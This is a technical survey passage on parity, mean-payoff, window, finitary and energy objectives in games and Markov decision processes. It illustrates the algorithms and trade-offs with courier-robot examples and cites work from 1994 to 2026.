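OpenAI's linear programming algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and inequalities. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that in older polynomial-time methods, the number of operations also grows with the length of the numbers in the input. A linear program can find an optimal policy for an MDP with discounted or average reward, so the number of operations no longer grows with the number of digits in the rewards, the probabilities or a discount factor close to 1.

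Games are harder to express as linear programs. The values in a one-player problem satisfy linear inequalities, and minimising their sum gives the best policy. With two players, the value is a maximum at some vertices and a minimum at others, but a linear program optimises in only one direction. In 2009 Sven Schewe solved this problem for parity and mean-payoff games by replacing each value v with Bᵛ, where B is a large number. Adding a reward r to a value then becomes multiplying by the constant Bʳ, and taking the larger of two values becomes almost the same as adding them. With B = 10, for example, the base-10 logarithm of 10⁷ + 10³ is about 7.00004, which is close to the larger of 7 and 3. Both operations are linear, so only the minimum remains, and inequalities can express it.

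The drawback is that the coefficients can be very long. In the ten-state parity game, a reward of 10,000 becomes the coefficient B¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 10,000 digits even for B = 10. In general, the number of digits in a coefficient grows exponentially with the number of digits in the original reward.

Together with Schewe's reduction, the new algorithm solves parity and mean-payoff games in a polynomial number of arithmetic operations. This does not amount to polynomial time on a real computer, because writing out a single coefficient can take exponential time. Starting from 2, thirty squarings give a number with more than 300 million digits. A program can instead calculate with short descriptions of the numbers, such as "square this 30 times", but it must then decide which of two numbers described this way is larger. No general polynomial-time method is known for this problem, called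 PosSLP. The linear programming result alone would therefore have left parity games without a polynomial-time algorithm.

### When both players move at once

Perfect information is essential, but in many reactive systems components act at the same moment, and a player who cannot see the opponent's current move may have to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that deciding whether the value of such a game reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as PosSLP. This holds even when the objective is only to reach a target, so it also holds for the mean payoff.

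Approximating the value is more promising, although a good strategy can be hard to write down. For reaching a target, a nearly optimal strategy may need probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space. For the mean payoff, it may need infinite memory. Asadi and Chatterjee nevertheless show that approximate values have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time, so this problem now has much the same status that turn-based games had for three decades. The main evidence that it might be difficult was that it is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, but the polynomial-time algorithm for those games means that the comparison no longer suggests difficulty.

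## 1994 to 2015: what a limit forgives, and objectives that bound the wait

Fast algorithms for parity and mean-payoff games help a designer only if these objectives describe good behaviour. The main objection is that the objectives allow delays and losses that no user would accept. Suppose the courier robot waits a year before its first trip to the depot and doubles the wait before each later trip. It still visits the depot infinitely often, so it satisfies the parity objective. An observer also cannot tell when a courier has stopped visiting for good, because however long the observer has waited, a later visit remains possible.

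Mean payoff has similar faults. A finite loss never changes it, and bias optimality counts such losses only to break ties between policies with equal averages. A good average can also hide long bad stretches. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (Gaba and Guha, 2025) gives two examples. In the first, the rewards are one −1 and one 1, then two −1s and two 1s, then three of each, and so on. The mean payoff is 0, although the stretches of −1 grow without bound. In the second, a power plant that must deliver 10 megawatts on average can produce 240 megawatts for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23, which is of little use if nobody can store the energy.

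### What a parity automaton can remember

An early mistake can make a run violate a parity objective, whatever happens later. The parity condition on the product is prefix-independent, but the requirement it encodes need not be, because the automaton can record a violation in its state. For "never enter the pit", the automaton needs only two states, "clean" with priority 0 and "violated" with priority 1. Entering the pit moves it to "violated", which it never leaves. A single visit at step 5 therefore leaves 1 as the only priority that recurs, and the run violates the objective. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, note that a slight change to the game graph turns any safety objective into a parity objective with two priorities.

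A mean-payoff objective alone has no such memory. The pit on the courier's map ends all earnings only because the courier cannot get out. If the pit had a ramp, the courier could fall in, climb out and still average 1. The designer could add the automaton to the model and penalise the courier at every step after a violation. This would lower the average, but only because the automaton's state records the violation.

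What parity does forgive is delay. Between 1994 and 2013, researchers proposed several objectives that limit it.

### Finitary fairness: a bound that nobody has to name

The first proposal, Alur and Henzinger's *Finitary fairness* (1994), argued that the usual definition of a fair scheduler is often too weak. Suppose two processes, l and r, share a processor. A schedule is fair if both run infinitely often. It is k-bounded if neither process runs more than k times in a row, and bounded if it is k-bounded for some k. The schedule l r l l r l l l r …, in which l runs one more time before each new turn of r, is fair but not bounded. Finitary fairness requires a bounded schedule. The bound k can be arbitrarily large and can differ between schedules, but the waits within a schedule cannot grow without limit.

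In general, the finitary version of a requirement consists of every run that belongs to some ω-regular safety property contained in the requirement. For fair schedules, these runs are exactly the bounded ones. Suppose an automaton with k states recognises a safety property that contains only fair schedules. If it could read l more than k times in a row, it would visit some state twice while doing so. It could then repeat that loop forever and accept an unfair schedule, in which r never runs again.

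No finite automaton recognises the set of all bounded schedules, because k has no upper limit. Alur and Henzinger prove this by considering the fair schedules that are not bounded. If the bounded schedules formed an ω-regular set, these would too. Every non-empty ω-regular set contains a sequence that eventually repeats one finite block forever. In a fair schedule, that block contains both l and r, so the schedule would be bounded, which is a contradiction.

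Replacing ordinary fairness with finitary fairness does not change which temporal-logic specifications a finite-state program satisfies, but it makes a large difference in distributed computing. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that processes with no timing guarantees cannot be sure of reaching agreement if even one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger show that agreement becomes possible under finitary fairness, however many processes fail, because a protocol can keep lengthening its waiting periods until they exceed the unknown bound.

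No finite observation can refute finitary fairness, however, because any finite schedule can continue as a bounded one. A monitor can detect violations only if the bound k is known, which makes the requirement a safety property in the sense of Alpern and Schneider.

### Discounting as a way to grade requirements

In 2003 Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Rupak Majumdar proposed replacing yes-or-no verdicts with discounted scores, arguing in *Discounting the future in systems theory* that a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. In *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus* (2003), de Alfaro objected that a system counts as reaching its goal even if it takes much longer than the system's life expectancy. In the discounted version, a run that reaches its goal after k steps scores αᵏ, where α lies between 0 and 1, and a run that stays safe for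 k steps scores 1 − αᵏ. With α = 0.99, reaching the goal scores 0.90 after ten steps and 0.00004 after a thousand.

After n steps, an observer knows either score to within αⁿ. Discounting also makes the verdict less sensitive to small errors in the model. Suppose a designer assumes that a machine never breaks down, but it actually breaks down with probability one in a million at each step. Correcting the error lowers the probability that the machine stays safe forever from 1 to 0, but lowers its expected discounted safety score at α = 0.99 only to about 0.9999. *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (2003) extended discounting to a temporal logic whose formulas have values between 0 and 1, and researchers later adapted discounted temporal logic for learning agents.

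Recurring events are harder to discount. De Alfaro mentions several options for "visit the depot infinitely often", including the time until the first visit, the number of visits and the time until the second visit. If only the first visit counts, a courier that drives to the depot at once scores the same whether or not it ever returns. The designer must also choose α, which fixes a time scale. If a more detailed model splits every step into ten, a score of αᵏ becomes α¹⁰ᵏ unless the designer adjusts α.

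### Finitary parity

Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger applied the finitary idea to parity games in 2006. When a run visits an odd priority, the wait is the number of steps until it next visits a smaller even priority, or infinity if it never does. A run satisfies the finitary parity objective if, from some point on, all its waits stay below some bound. The objective therefore allows infinite waits, as long as there are only finitely many of them.

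A machine with the same structure as an example by Chatterjee and colleagues shows the difference from ordinary parity. A fault has priority 1. The agent calls a technician and waits in a state with priority 2 until the technician makes a repair, which has priority 0. The environment decides how long the technician takes. Another fault then occurs.

The agent wins the ordinary parity game. If the technician always comes eventually, priority 0 recurs, and if the technician stops coming, only priority 2 recurs. But the environment can make the technician take one step longer each time, so the waits grow without bound and the agent loses the finitary game. This difference requires at least three priorities, because with two the same player wins under both objectives.

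The algorithm uses a simpler game, which the agent wins if the smallest priority that ever appears is even. It finds the states where the opponent wins this game, removes every state from which the opponent can force the token there, and repeats. In the part that remains, the agent has a positional strategy that answers every odd priority within n steps, where n is the number of states. The agent also wins from any state where it can force the token into this part, so the algorithm removes this part and those states, then starts again on the rest. The total time is proportional to n²m, where m is the number of edges.

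Until November 2026, this made the stricter objective easier to solve than ordinary parity. The agent needs no memory, and *Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs* (2022) proves that this holds even on infinite graphs. The opponent may need infinite memory, because it has to count ever longer delays.

Finding the shortest possible bound is harder. According to *Games with Costs and Delays* (2017), a strategy that achieves the shortest bound can need exponentially more memory than one that achieves some bound. Designers can also set the permitted delay themselves, as in *Window Parity Games* (2016), where a smaller even priority must follow each odd one within a given number of steps.

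### Prompt-LTL: one bound for every run

LTL can express "within k steps" by nesting the "next" operator k times, but the designer has to know k, and a large k makes the formula and its automaton very large. Designers therefore often write "eventually" when they mean "within a reasonable time". *From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2007) added a "prompt-eventually" operator to LTL. A system satisfies a formula with this operator if there is a single k such that, on every run, each event the operator requires happens within k steps of when the requirement arises.

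Promptness requires one bound for all runs, whereas finitary parity allows each run its own. Suppose a warning light is off at first, may come on for one step at any time, and then stays off forever. On each run, the wait until the light stays off is finite. But the light can come on after any number of steps, so no single bound covers every run. Promptness is therefore a property of the whole system and cannot be expressed as a set of good runs.

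To avoid searching for k, the synthesis method of Kupferman and colleagues gives the controller an extra output that is either red or green and must change colour infinitely often. The changes divide a run into blocks of a single colour. The method then replaces "promptly" with "before the end of the next block, or immediately after it", which ordinary LTL can express.

This requirement alone would allow ever longer blocks, but a controller with finitely many states cannot produce them. If a controller with n states kept the same colour for more than n + 1 steps, it would repeat a state and could then loop forever without changing colour. Every block therefore has at most n + 1 steps, and no wait exceeds 2n + 2. In the worst case, synthesis and checking a finished system are no harder than for LTL. The bound can be enormous, because n can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

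A controller can guarantee promptness only if it gets to act. In systems whose processes run at independent speeds, a scheduler could postpone a process for longer and longer periods. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) assumes bounded fairness because without it only trivial prompt requirements can hold in such systems.

### Window mean payoff

A similar fix works for averages. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) requires the average to reach its threshold within a limited time. In the fixed version, the designer chooses a length ℓ, and from some point on, every position in the run must begin a window of at most ℓ steps whose average reaches the threshold. The bounded version requires only that some such ℓ exist. With a limit of one hour, the power plant's average output, measured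 from any moment after some point, would have to reach 10 megawatts within an hour.

Both versions still allow any finite loss at the start. The stricter direct variant applies the condition from the first step. With a fixed ℓ it is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation after ℓ steps. It therefore resolves both parts of the original objection, if the designer can name a suitable ℓ.

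The algorithm for the fixed version first subtracts the threshold from every reward, so that a good window is one with a non-negative sum. For each state and each i from 1 to ℓ, it computes the largest sum that the agent can guarantee after exactly i steps. It removes the states where all these sums are negative and repeats the calculation on the rest, because the agent must be able to start another good window wherever the last one ends. This solves the direct variant. The agent also wins the ordinary fixed version from any state where it can force play into a winning region.

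The agent has to track only one window at a time. A window's sum is negative at every moment before it first returns to zero or above. The steps from any of those moments to that point therefore have a positive sum, so the windows that began there have also reached the threshold.

| Objective in a game without chance | Agent's memory | Opponent's memory | Time to find the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
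| Parity | none | none | polynomial |
| Finitary parity | none | can be infinite | proportional to n²m |
| Mean payoff | none | none | polynomial |
| Window mean payoff, given ℓ | at most proportional to nℓ | at most proportional to nℓ | polynomial in the size of the game and ℓ |
| Window mean payoff, some ℓ | none | can be infinite | at least as hard as mean payoff |

If the agent can guarantee an average strictly above the threshold, it can also satisfy the bounded version. A window of (n − 1)(nW + 1) steps is enough, where W is the largest absolute reward after the subtraction. A positional strategy with such an average produces only cycles with a positive sum, and these offset any losses within that many steps.

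This can fail if the best guaranteed average equals the threshold. Suppose the agent repeatedly loses 1 and gets it back, and in between the opponent can keep the token on an edge worth 0 for as long as it likes. The average is 0 whatever the opponent does, but the opponent can make each wait longer than the last, just as the technician can with each repair.

Controlling several averages at once is far harder. Chatterjee and colleagues mention a server that has to keep the mean waiting times of two types of request balanced within a reasonable period. With several averages and a given ℓ, finding the winner takes exponential time in the worst case. If ℓ is not given, the time needed grows faster than a tower of exponentials, even one whose height increases with the size of the input.

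### Does a finite controller meet a bound anyway?

Limits have advantages in a specification. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn give the example of a lift that must eventually answer every call. The time it needs depends in a complicated way on its position and the other calls, and a designer may not want to state a bound for each case. Their *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (2009) adds that nobody may know in advance which bound is achievable. "Eventually" also keeps its meaning when a model divides each movement into smaller steps, while "within ten steps" does not. These are good arguments against naming a number, but not against finitary objectives, which also leave the number open.

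A stronger defence is that the doubling courier is unrealistic, because it needs an unlimited counter and synthesis tools build controllers with finite memory. Suppose a finite-memory controller guarantees infinitely many depot visits in a finite game without chance, and the game and the controller's memory together have N states. If the courier stayed away for more than N steps, some combined state would occur twice in that time. The environment could then repeat the moves between the two occurrences forever, and the courier would never return. This would contradict the controller's guarantee, so no wait can be longer than N steps.

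This argument works only if repeating the loop forever violates the objective. While the machine waits for its technician, the loop contains only priority 2, so repeating it satisfies the parity objective. *Faster Algorithms for Finitary Games* (Horn, 2007) draws the same distinction between Büchi objectives, for which shortcuts on a finite graph can always prevent unbounded waits, and parity objectives, for which some games have no bounded solution.

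Even when a strategy with bounded waits exists, a synthesis algorithm may return one without them. In another example by Chatterjee and colleagues, an arbiter serves two types of request, and each type must receive infinitely many grants if it makes infinitely many requests. One strategy always serves the latest request first, and the other serves requests in order of arrival. Both satisfy the objective. Under the first, new requests of one type can delay an old request of the other for as long as they keep arriving. If this continues forever, the delayed type has made only finitely many requests, so the objective still holds. Serving in order of arrival answers every request within six steps.

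A guaranteed bound can also be too large to be useful. With a few dozen on-off signals, N can exceed a billion steps. *Prompt Delay* (2016) studies controllers that see some of the input in advance, and guarantees a wait of at most 2 to the power 2n² + 2 for an automaton with n states. For n = 5 this is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ steps, or more than 140 years at a million steps per second. A particular controller may have a much shorter wait, but a designer can't conclude that from the theorem alone.

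### When chance decides how long to wait

The argument from finite memory fails when the environment is random. Alur and Henzinger mention a scheduler that tosses a coin at every step to choose between two processes. Its schedule is fair with probability 1 but bounded with probability 0, because for every k, more than k heads in a row will eventually occur. Likewise, the courier on the snowy road needs only two attempts on average to reach the depot, but with probability 1 no bound holds for all its waits.

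Windows have the same effect on averages. A job that pays 1 or 0 at each step, depending on a fair coin toss, has a mean payoff of 1/2 with probability 1. Its window mean payoff is 0 for every ℓ, because runs of ℓ zeros keep occurring, even when they are rare. For ℓ = 20, the probability that a given window is all zeros is about one in a million. A bound on the wait therefore makes recurring chance events count almost as if an opponent controlled them. That suits a power plant supplying a hospital, but it is too strict for a courier that can tolerate an occasional long wait. A limit on the average wait, or on the probability of a long one, suits the courier better.

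Work from 2025 and 2026 combines window objectives with probabilistic ones. Gaba and Guha maximise the expected window mean payoff of an MDP while guaranteeing a minimum on every run. For a given window length ℓ, this takes polynomial time, and the agent needs only finite memory. It follows the policy with the highest expected payoff and switches at most once, to a policy that guarantees the minimum. With the ordinary mean payoff, an agent may have to alternate between the two goals forever, and can do better with infinite memory than with finite memory.

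Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, considers policies that must achieve one payoff threshold on every run and a higher one either with probability 1 or with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. In MDPs, the two probability requirements are equivalent on their own, but they differ once the guarantee for every run is added. Suppose an agent can apply repeatedly for a job that pays 1 per step, or settle permanently for one that pays 1/2. Each application succeeds with probability 1/2, and the agent earns nothing while applying. An agent that keeps applying until it succeeds gets the better job with probability 1, but on one possible run it never succeeds and earns nothing. If it settles after 20 failures, it averages at least 1/2 on every run and gets the better job with a probability of about 0.999999. Allowing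 more attempts brings that probability closer to 1, but no policy reaches 1 while guaranteeing 1/2 on every run.

The agent has to count its attempts, and Gaba shows that the memory this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. If the better job required six lucky draws in a row, each with probability 1/10, an agent would have to allow about 4.6 million attempts before settling in order to have a 99% chance of getting it.

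## 2005 to 2018: requiring parity while maximising the average

Bounds on waiting make a parity objective stricter. A designer can instead leave the parity objective unchanged and add a mean payoff to rank the controllers that satisfy it.

### Ranking the controllers that comply

A specification usually has many correct implementations, and a synthesis tool may return any of them unless the designer states a preference. In *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) discuss an arbiter that grants each client access in turn, whether or not it has asked. The designer could forbid a second grant before a new request, but such rules are easy to forget and hard to get right, and they often leave no correct implementation. A deadline for grants would have to change with the number of clients.

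Bloem and colleagues express preferences as rewards. They compare three controllers that must grant each request from a single client in the same step or the next. Each controller's score is its mean payoff on the least favourable sequence of requests.

| Controller | Reward 1 for each step without a grant | Reward 1 for each step without an unnecessary grant |
|---|---|---|
| Grants at every step | 0 | 0 |
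| Grants each request at once | 0 | 1 |
| Delays the grant by a step where possible | 1/2 | 1 |

The first reward favours the slow controller, which can answer two requests with one grant. The second reward rules out the controller that grants constantly, but it does not distinguish between the other two. A designer who also cares about speed needs another reward for quick grants and must decide which reward takes precedence.

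If one reward always takes precedence over another, a single number can combine both. In a game with n states whose second reward is between 0 and R, multiplying the first reward by n²R + 1 and adding the second gives the right order. If two simple cycles have different mean first rewards, those means differ by at least 1/n², so after the multiplication this difference outweighs any difference in the second reward.

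Krishnendu Chatterjee, Laurent Doyen and Thomas Henzinger provided the general framework in 2008 with quantitative languages. A quantitative language gives each infinite sequence a number, whereas an ordinary language only divides sequences into good and bad. A mean-payoff automaton defines a quantitative language by attaching a reward to each transition and averaging the rewards along the run.

Mean-payoff automata cannot replace parity automata. Suppose a deterministic mean-payoff automaton gave 1 to every run that visits the depot infinitely often and 0 to every other run. From any state it can reach, its average on an endless stretch without visits would have to be 0. If each stretch between visits is far longer than everything before it, the average keeps returning to almost 0, although the visits never stop. The automaton would therefore give this run 0 instead of 1. Since finite automata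 cannot check averages either, neither formalism covers the other. (Puri's rewards do not contradict this, because they preserve only the winner of a game, not the verdict on each run.)

### Mean-payoff parity games

*Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, 2005) introduced the combined objective. A run that satisfies the parity condition scores its mean payoff, and any other run scores minus infinity, so a high average cannot compensate for violating parity.

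A courier that always stays k steps between trips to the depot averages k/(k + 2), which is below 1. The courier can reach a long-run average of 1 by making each stay longer than the last, because the trips then continue forever but the share of time they take tends to zero. With stays of 1, 2, 3, … steps, its average is 0.73 after ten trips, 0.96 after a hundred and 0.996 after a thousand.

No controller with finite memory achieves an average of 1. If the map and the controller's memory together have N states, a deterministic courier eventually repeats a cycle of at most N steps. To satisfy parity, this cycle must include a trip to the depot, which takes two steps that earn nothing, so the average is at most 1 − 2/N. The only positional strategy that satisfies parity shuttles constantly and averages 0. Parity games and mean-payoff games each have optimal positional strategies, but optimal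 play for the combined objective can require infinite memory even without an opponent.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an optimal strategy nevertheless always exists if the agent can satisfy the parity condition. Their proof builds on the recursive method for parity games. Suppose the smallest priority is 0 and the agent can satisfy parity from every vertex. As in Zielonka's proof, let A be the set of vertices from which the agent can force a visit to priority 0. The algorithm first solves the smaller game outside A. It then solves an ordinary mean-payoff game on the whole graph, except that the opponent can also stop at any vertex outside A and give the agent the value of the smaller game. The lowest value in this mean-payoff game is also the lowest value in the original game.

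The agent can secure this value by playing in rounds. It begins each round with an optimal strategy for the mean-payoff game. After a set number of steps, it switches to a good strategy for the smaller game for as long as the token stays outside A. When the token is in A, the agent forces a visit to priority 0 and starts the next round.

If some round never ends, the strategy for the smaller game ensures both parity and the average. If every round ends, the play visits priority 0 infinitely often. The first part of each round grows so quickly that forcing these visits has no effect on the long-run average. The algorithm then fixes the values it has found and continues with the remaining vertices. When the smallest priority is 1, a similar step finds the vertices with the highest value instead.

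*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) shows that the opponent needs no memory in mean-payoff parity games. *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić, 2018) improved on the running time of the recursive method. The preprints of October 2026 also cover these games.

### A specification without a best controller

A designer can build a controller that comes as close to the optimum as desired. Bloem and colleagues prove this for all mean-payoff parity games by limiting how long the agent plays for the average in each round. To come within ε of 1, the courier has to stay at least 2/ε − 2 steps between trips, which is 1,998 steps for ε = 0.001.

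The tolerance ε determines how often the courier visits the depot. A designer who asks for a more accurate solution gets a courier that goes longer between visits. A controller that visits less often always scores higher, so the objective gives no basis for choosing a particular ε.

The problem lies in the specification, which requires visits but gives them no value. If frequent visits matter, the designer has to reward them or limit the time between them. Suppose each trip to the depot earned 3. A courier that stays k steps between trips would then average (k + 3)/(k + 2), which is highest for k = 0, so constant shuttling would be optimal and need no memory. If a trip earns less than 2, longer stays raise the average, and if it earns more than 2, they lower it. The designer therefore has to set this reward carefully too, but the choice is at least explicit.

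In other cases, the two objectives do not conflict. Bloem and colleagues show that if some finite-memory strategy is optimal, a positional one is too. More memory can bring a controller closer to the optimum, but if no positional strategy reaches it, no strategy with finite memory does either.

### A resource that must never run out

The mean payoff allows any finite loss, which is unacceptable if the rewards represent changes in a battery's charge. *Energy Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2010) combines parity with an energy condition, which requires that the initial charge plus the sum of all rewards so far never fall below zero. Once the initial charge is fixed, this condition is a safety property, because a single moment with a negative charge violates it.

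Suppose the courier gains one unit of charge for each step in the field and uses five for each of the two moves in a trip to the depot. It can start with an empty battery, charge for ten steps, visit the depot and repeat forever. Longer stays would bring no benefit, so the courier only has to count to ten. If each move used a million units, it would have to count to two million. The required memory can therefore grow exponentially with the number of digits in the rewards, but it stays finite.

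The proof for a single player also shows that if some run satisfies both conditions, an initial charge of (n − 1)W is enough, where n is the number of states and W the largest absolute reward. Consider the states that recur on such a run. If they allow a cycle with a positive sum, the agent can repeat it until the charge exceeds 2(n − 1)W, which is enough to go to the smallest recurring priority and back, because each way uses at most (n − 1)W. If there is no such cycle, all the run's cycles must eventually have sum zero, since negative ones would drain the battery. One of these cycles passes through the smallest recurring priority, and the agent can repeat it forever.

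With d priorities, an agent facing an opponent needs memory at most proportional to n·d·W, and the opponent needs none. The agent alternates between a positional strategy that protects its charge and another that works towards the required priority. The first strategy must ensure that every cycle either has a positive sum or has a sum of zero and an even smallest priority. To find such a strategy, Chatterjee and Doyen add tiny bonuses for even priorities and tiny penalties for odd ones, much as in Puri's reduction. These adjustments are too small to change the sign of a cycle's sum unless the original sum is zero.

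Energy parity games and mean-payoff parity games are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, although only mean-payoff parity games can require infinite memory. One can test whether the mean payoff can be at least 0 by adding 1/(n + 1) to every reward and solving the resulting energy parity game. This works because the value of a mean-payoff parity game is a fraction with denominator at most n, so it cannot lie strictly between −1/n and 0. If the agent can guarantee an average of at least −1/(n + 1), the value must be at least 0.

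The original courier, which has three states, illustrates this. To test for an average of 1, we subtract 1 from each reward. Staying in the field then gives 0 and each move of a trip gives −1, so any initial charge eventually runs out. If we add 1/4 to each of these rewards, staying gives 1/4 and a whole trip loses 3/2, so six steps in the field make up for each trip. The courier wins this energy game with a counter that goes up to six, which proves that it can reach an average of 1 in the original game, though only with infinite memory.

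### Averages when chance decides

The games above assume the worst possible environment, which can hide important differences between controllers. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) describes two controllers that share a resource between two clients. The first alternates between the clients whatever they request. The second grants requests at once and alternates only when both clients ask. If both clients ask at every step, neither controller can avoid delays, so their worst-case scores are the same. If requests are rare and random, the first controller makes about half of them wait a step, while the second delays almost none.

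When the requests follow a probability distribution, the problem becomes an MDP. Its analysis relies on end components, which are sets of states and actions in which the agent can stay forever and reach every state from every other. Under any policy, the states the agent visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, use this fact to analyse a finite number of end components instead of infinitely many runs.

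An end component is good if its smallest priority is even. Inside one, the agent can follow a policy with the best average and keep returning to the smallest priority, but less and less often, which satisfies parity with probability 1 without lowering the average. For each even priority, the algorithm can find the end components in which that priority is the smallest and compute the best average there. It then finds a policy that reaches good components and maximises the expected average.

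All this takes polynomial time with methods available in 2011, when no polynomial-time algorithm for parity games was known. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues build an optimal policy by switching between two positional policies according to a counter. The counter may have to grow without limit, but a policy with a bounded counter can come as close to the optimum as desired. A linear program can determine whether the agent needs a counter at all.

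The courier can toss a coin instead of counting steps if a slightly lower average is acceptable. If it leaves the field with probability p at each step, its mean payoff is (1 − p)/(1 + p), or about 0.98 for p = 0.01. This policy needs no memory, whereas a deterministic courier has to count 98 steps to do equally well. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, prove that in any finite MDP a memoryless randomised policy can maximise the probability of satisfying parity with an average strictly above a threshold. Deterministic policies can need exponential memory for this. Against an opponent, a randomising agent may still need as many memory states as there are even priorities, but never more. If the average may also equal the threshold, infinite memory can again be necessary, as it is for a courier that must average at least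 1.

The coin weakens the parity guarantee, however, because on one possible run it never tells the courier to leave.

### Energy under random losses

Chatterjee and Doyen conclude that satisfying the energy condition with probability 1 is as demanding as satisfying it against an opponent who controls the random events. Any violation occurs after finitely many steps, so if one is possible, it has positive probability. For example, if an agent gains or loses one unit at each step depending on a fair coin toss, its mean payoff is 0 with probability 1, but any finite initial charge eventually runs out.

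They also claimed that finite memory is enough to satisfy energy and parity together with probability 1. In *MDPs with Energy-Parity Objectives* (2017), Mayr, Schewe and colleagues found an error in the proof and gave a counterexample. In one version of it, a robot gains one unit of charge with probability 2/3 in each round. Otherwise, it must either spend one unit or use an emergency generator, which adds one. The generator has priority 1 and everything else has priority 2, so the robot may use the generator only finitely often.

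The robot can succeed by using the generator only when it has to spend charge and its battery is empty. After each use, it has one unit of charge, and the probability that it ever needs the generator again is 1/4. The probability of at least n further uses is (1/4)^n, so with probability 1 the robot eventually stops needing the generator. But it must keep track of its charge, which can grow without limit.

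A battery with a fixed capacity would not be enough. If it held ten units, eleven losses in a row would force the robot to use the generator, and such streaks would keep occurring. Mayr and colleagues therefore propose a storage condition, under which no part of the run may lose more than a fixed number of units. If any policy can satisfy both this condition and parity with probability 1, then a policy with finite memory can too. The storage condition is the safer specification for a real battery, because a guarantee that assumes unlimited storage may not hold for it.

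### How firmly must parity hold?

For mean-payoff parity in an MDP, the best average depends on whether parity must hold on every run, with probability 1, or only with some lower probability. Suppose the courier now carries passengers. It can park and earn 0, or give a ride and earn 1. Each ride has a one in ten chance of ending at the depot, where a mechanic inspects the brakes, and the courier cannot get there any other way. If it keeps giving rides, it must keep having inspections. Parking has priority 2, a ride that ends elsewhere 1, and a ride that ends at the depot 0.

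If parity only has to hold with probability 1, the courier can give rides forever without using memory. Its average payoff is then 1, and the inspections recur with probability 1.

If parity has to hold on every run, the courier must allow for the possibility that no passenger ever wants to go to the depot. Only a ride can take it there, so after some finite number of rides without an inspection, it has to park permanently. This happens with positive probability, so no policy can both guarantee parity on every run and average 1 with probability 1.

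The courier can make this outcome as unlikely as it likes by becoming more patient. Suppose it allows 100 rides without an inspection at first, and one more after each inspection. The probability that it ever gives up is then below

0.9¹⁰⁰ + 0.9¹⁰¹ + 0.9¹⁰² + … ≈ 0.00027.

If the limit stayed at 100, the courier would give up with probability 1, after about 376,000 rides on average. The courier therefore needs unbounded memory to meet the guarantee on every run and still have a high average. In 2016, Shaull Almagor, Orna Kupferman and Yaron Velner studied this combination of a sure parity guarantee and a high expected average for known MDPs.

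Lowering the required probability can also lead an agent to violate the requirement deliberately. Suppose an agent must settle in one of two valleys, one with a depot and an average of 0.5, the other with no depot and an average of 1. If the agent must visit a depot infinitely often with probability 1, its best expected average is 0.5. If a probability of 0.9 is enough, it can choose the second valley with probability 0.1 and raise its expected average to 0.55. An optimiser will use the remaining 0.1 whenever violating the requirement raises the average, even if the designer meant it as an allowance for bad luck.

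In 2017, Raphaël Berthon, Mickael Randour and Jean-François Raskin studied policies that must satisfy one parity objective on every run and a second with at least a given probability. An agent cannot simply alternate between a policy for each objective, because switching too often can violate the first objective. The three researchers showed that deciding whether a suitable policy exists is in both NP and coNP, as is solving an ordinary parity game.

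### Learning the average without giving up parity

All the methods so far need the transition probabilities and the rewards. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, assume that the agent has to learn both during a single run. The agent knows the states, their priorities, the actions, which transitions are possible, and a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent learns each one when it first takes the corresponding transition.

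Before learning starts, the known transitions are enough to compute the states from which the agent can guarantee parity. The method removes all other states from the model and prepares a positional policy that satisfies parity from every remaining state. The agent can fall back on this policy at any time.

An agent that knows a lower bound on the probabilities can work out how long to wait before treating an event's absence as suspicious. Suppose the courier with passengers knows only that each ride has at least a 1 in 20 chance of ending at the depot. If it gives up after 194 rides without an inspection, and raises this limit by one after each inspection, the probability that it ever gives up is below 0.001. Without a lower bound, it could not choose a sufficient limit in advance.

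Inside a single end component, the basic method alternates between learning and optimisation. In a learning phase, the agent chooses actions at random and updates its estimates of the probabilities. In an optimisation phase, it follows a policy with the best average in the estimated model. If both phases lengthen at suitable rates, the estimates become exact in the limit and the share of time spent learning tends to zero. The agent then reaches the optimal average with probability 1, but it needs infinite memory.

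With finite memory, the agent must eventually stop updating its estimates, so there is always a small probability that an unlucky sample has left them wrong. Random exploration can also be slow, and the bound on the number of learning steps is exponential in the number of states.

If the end component is good and parity only has to hold with probability 1, the learning phases also satisfy parity. In each phase, the agent has at least a fixed positive probability of visiting the smallest priority, so it visits that priority infinitely often with probability 1. The agent must therefore keep inserting short random phases even after it stops updating its estimates.

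If parity must hold on every run, the agent also monitors these visits. If it goes too many phases without seeing the smallest priority, it switches permanently to the prepared policy. The permitted number of phases increases, as in the courier example, so that the total probability of a switch stays below a chosen γ.

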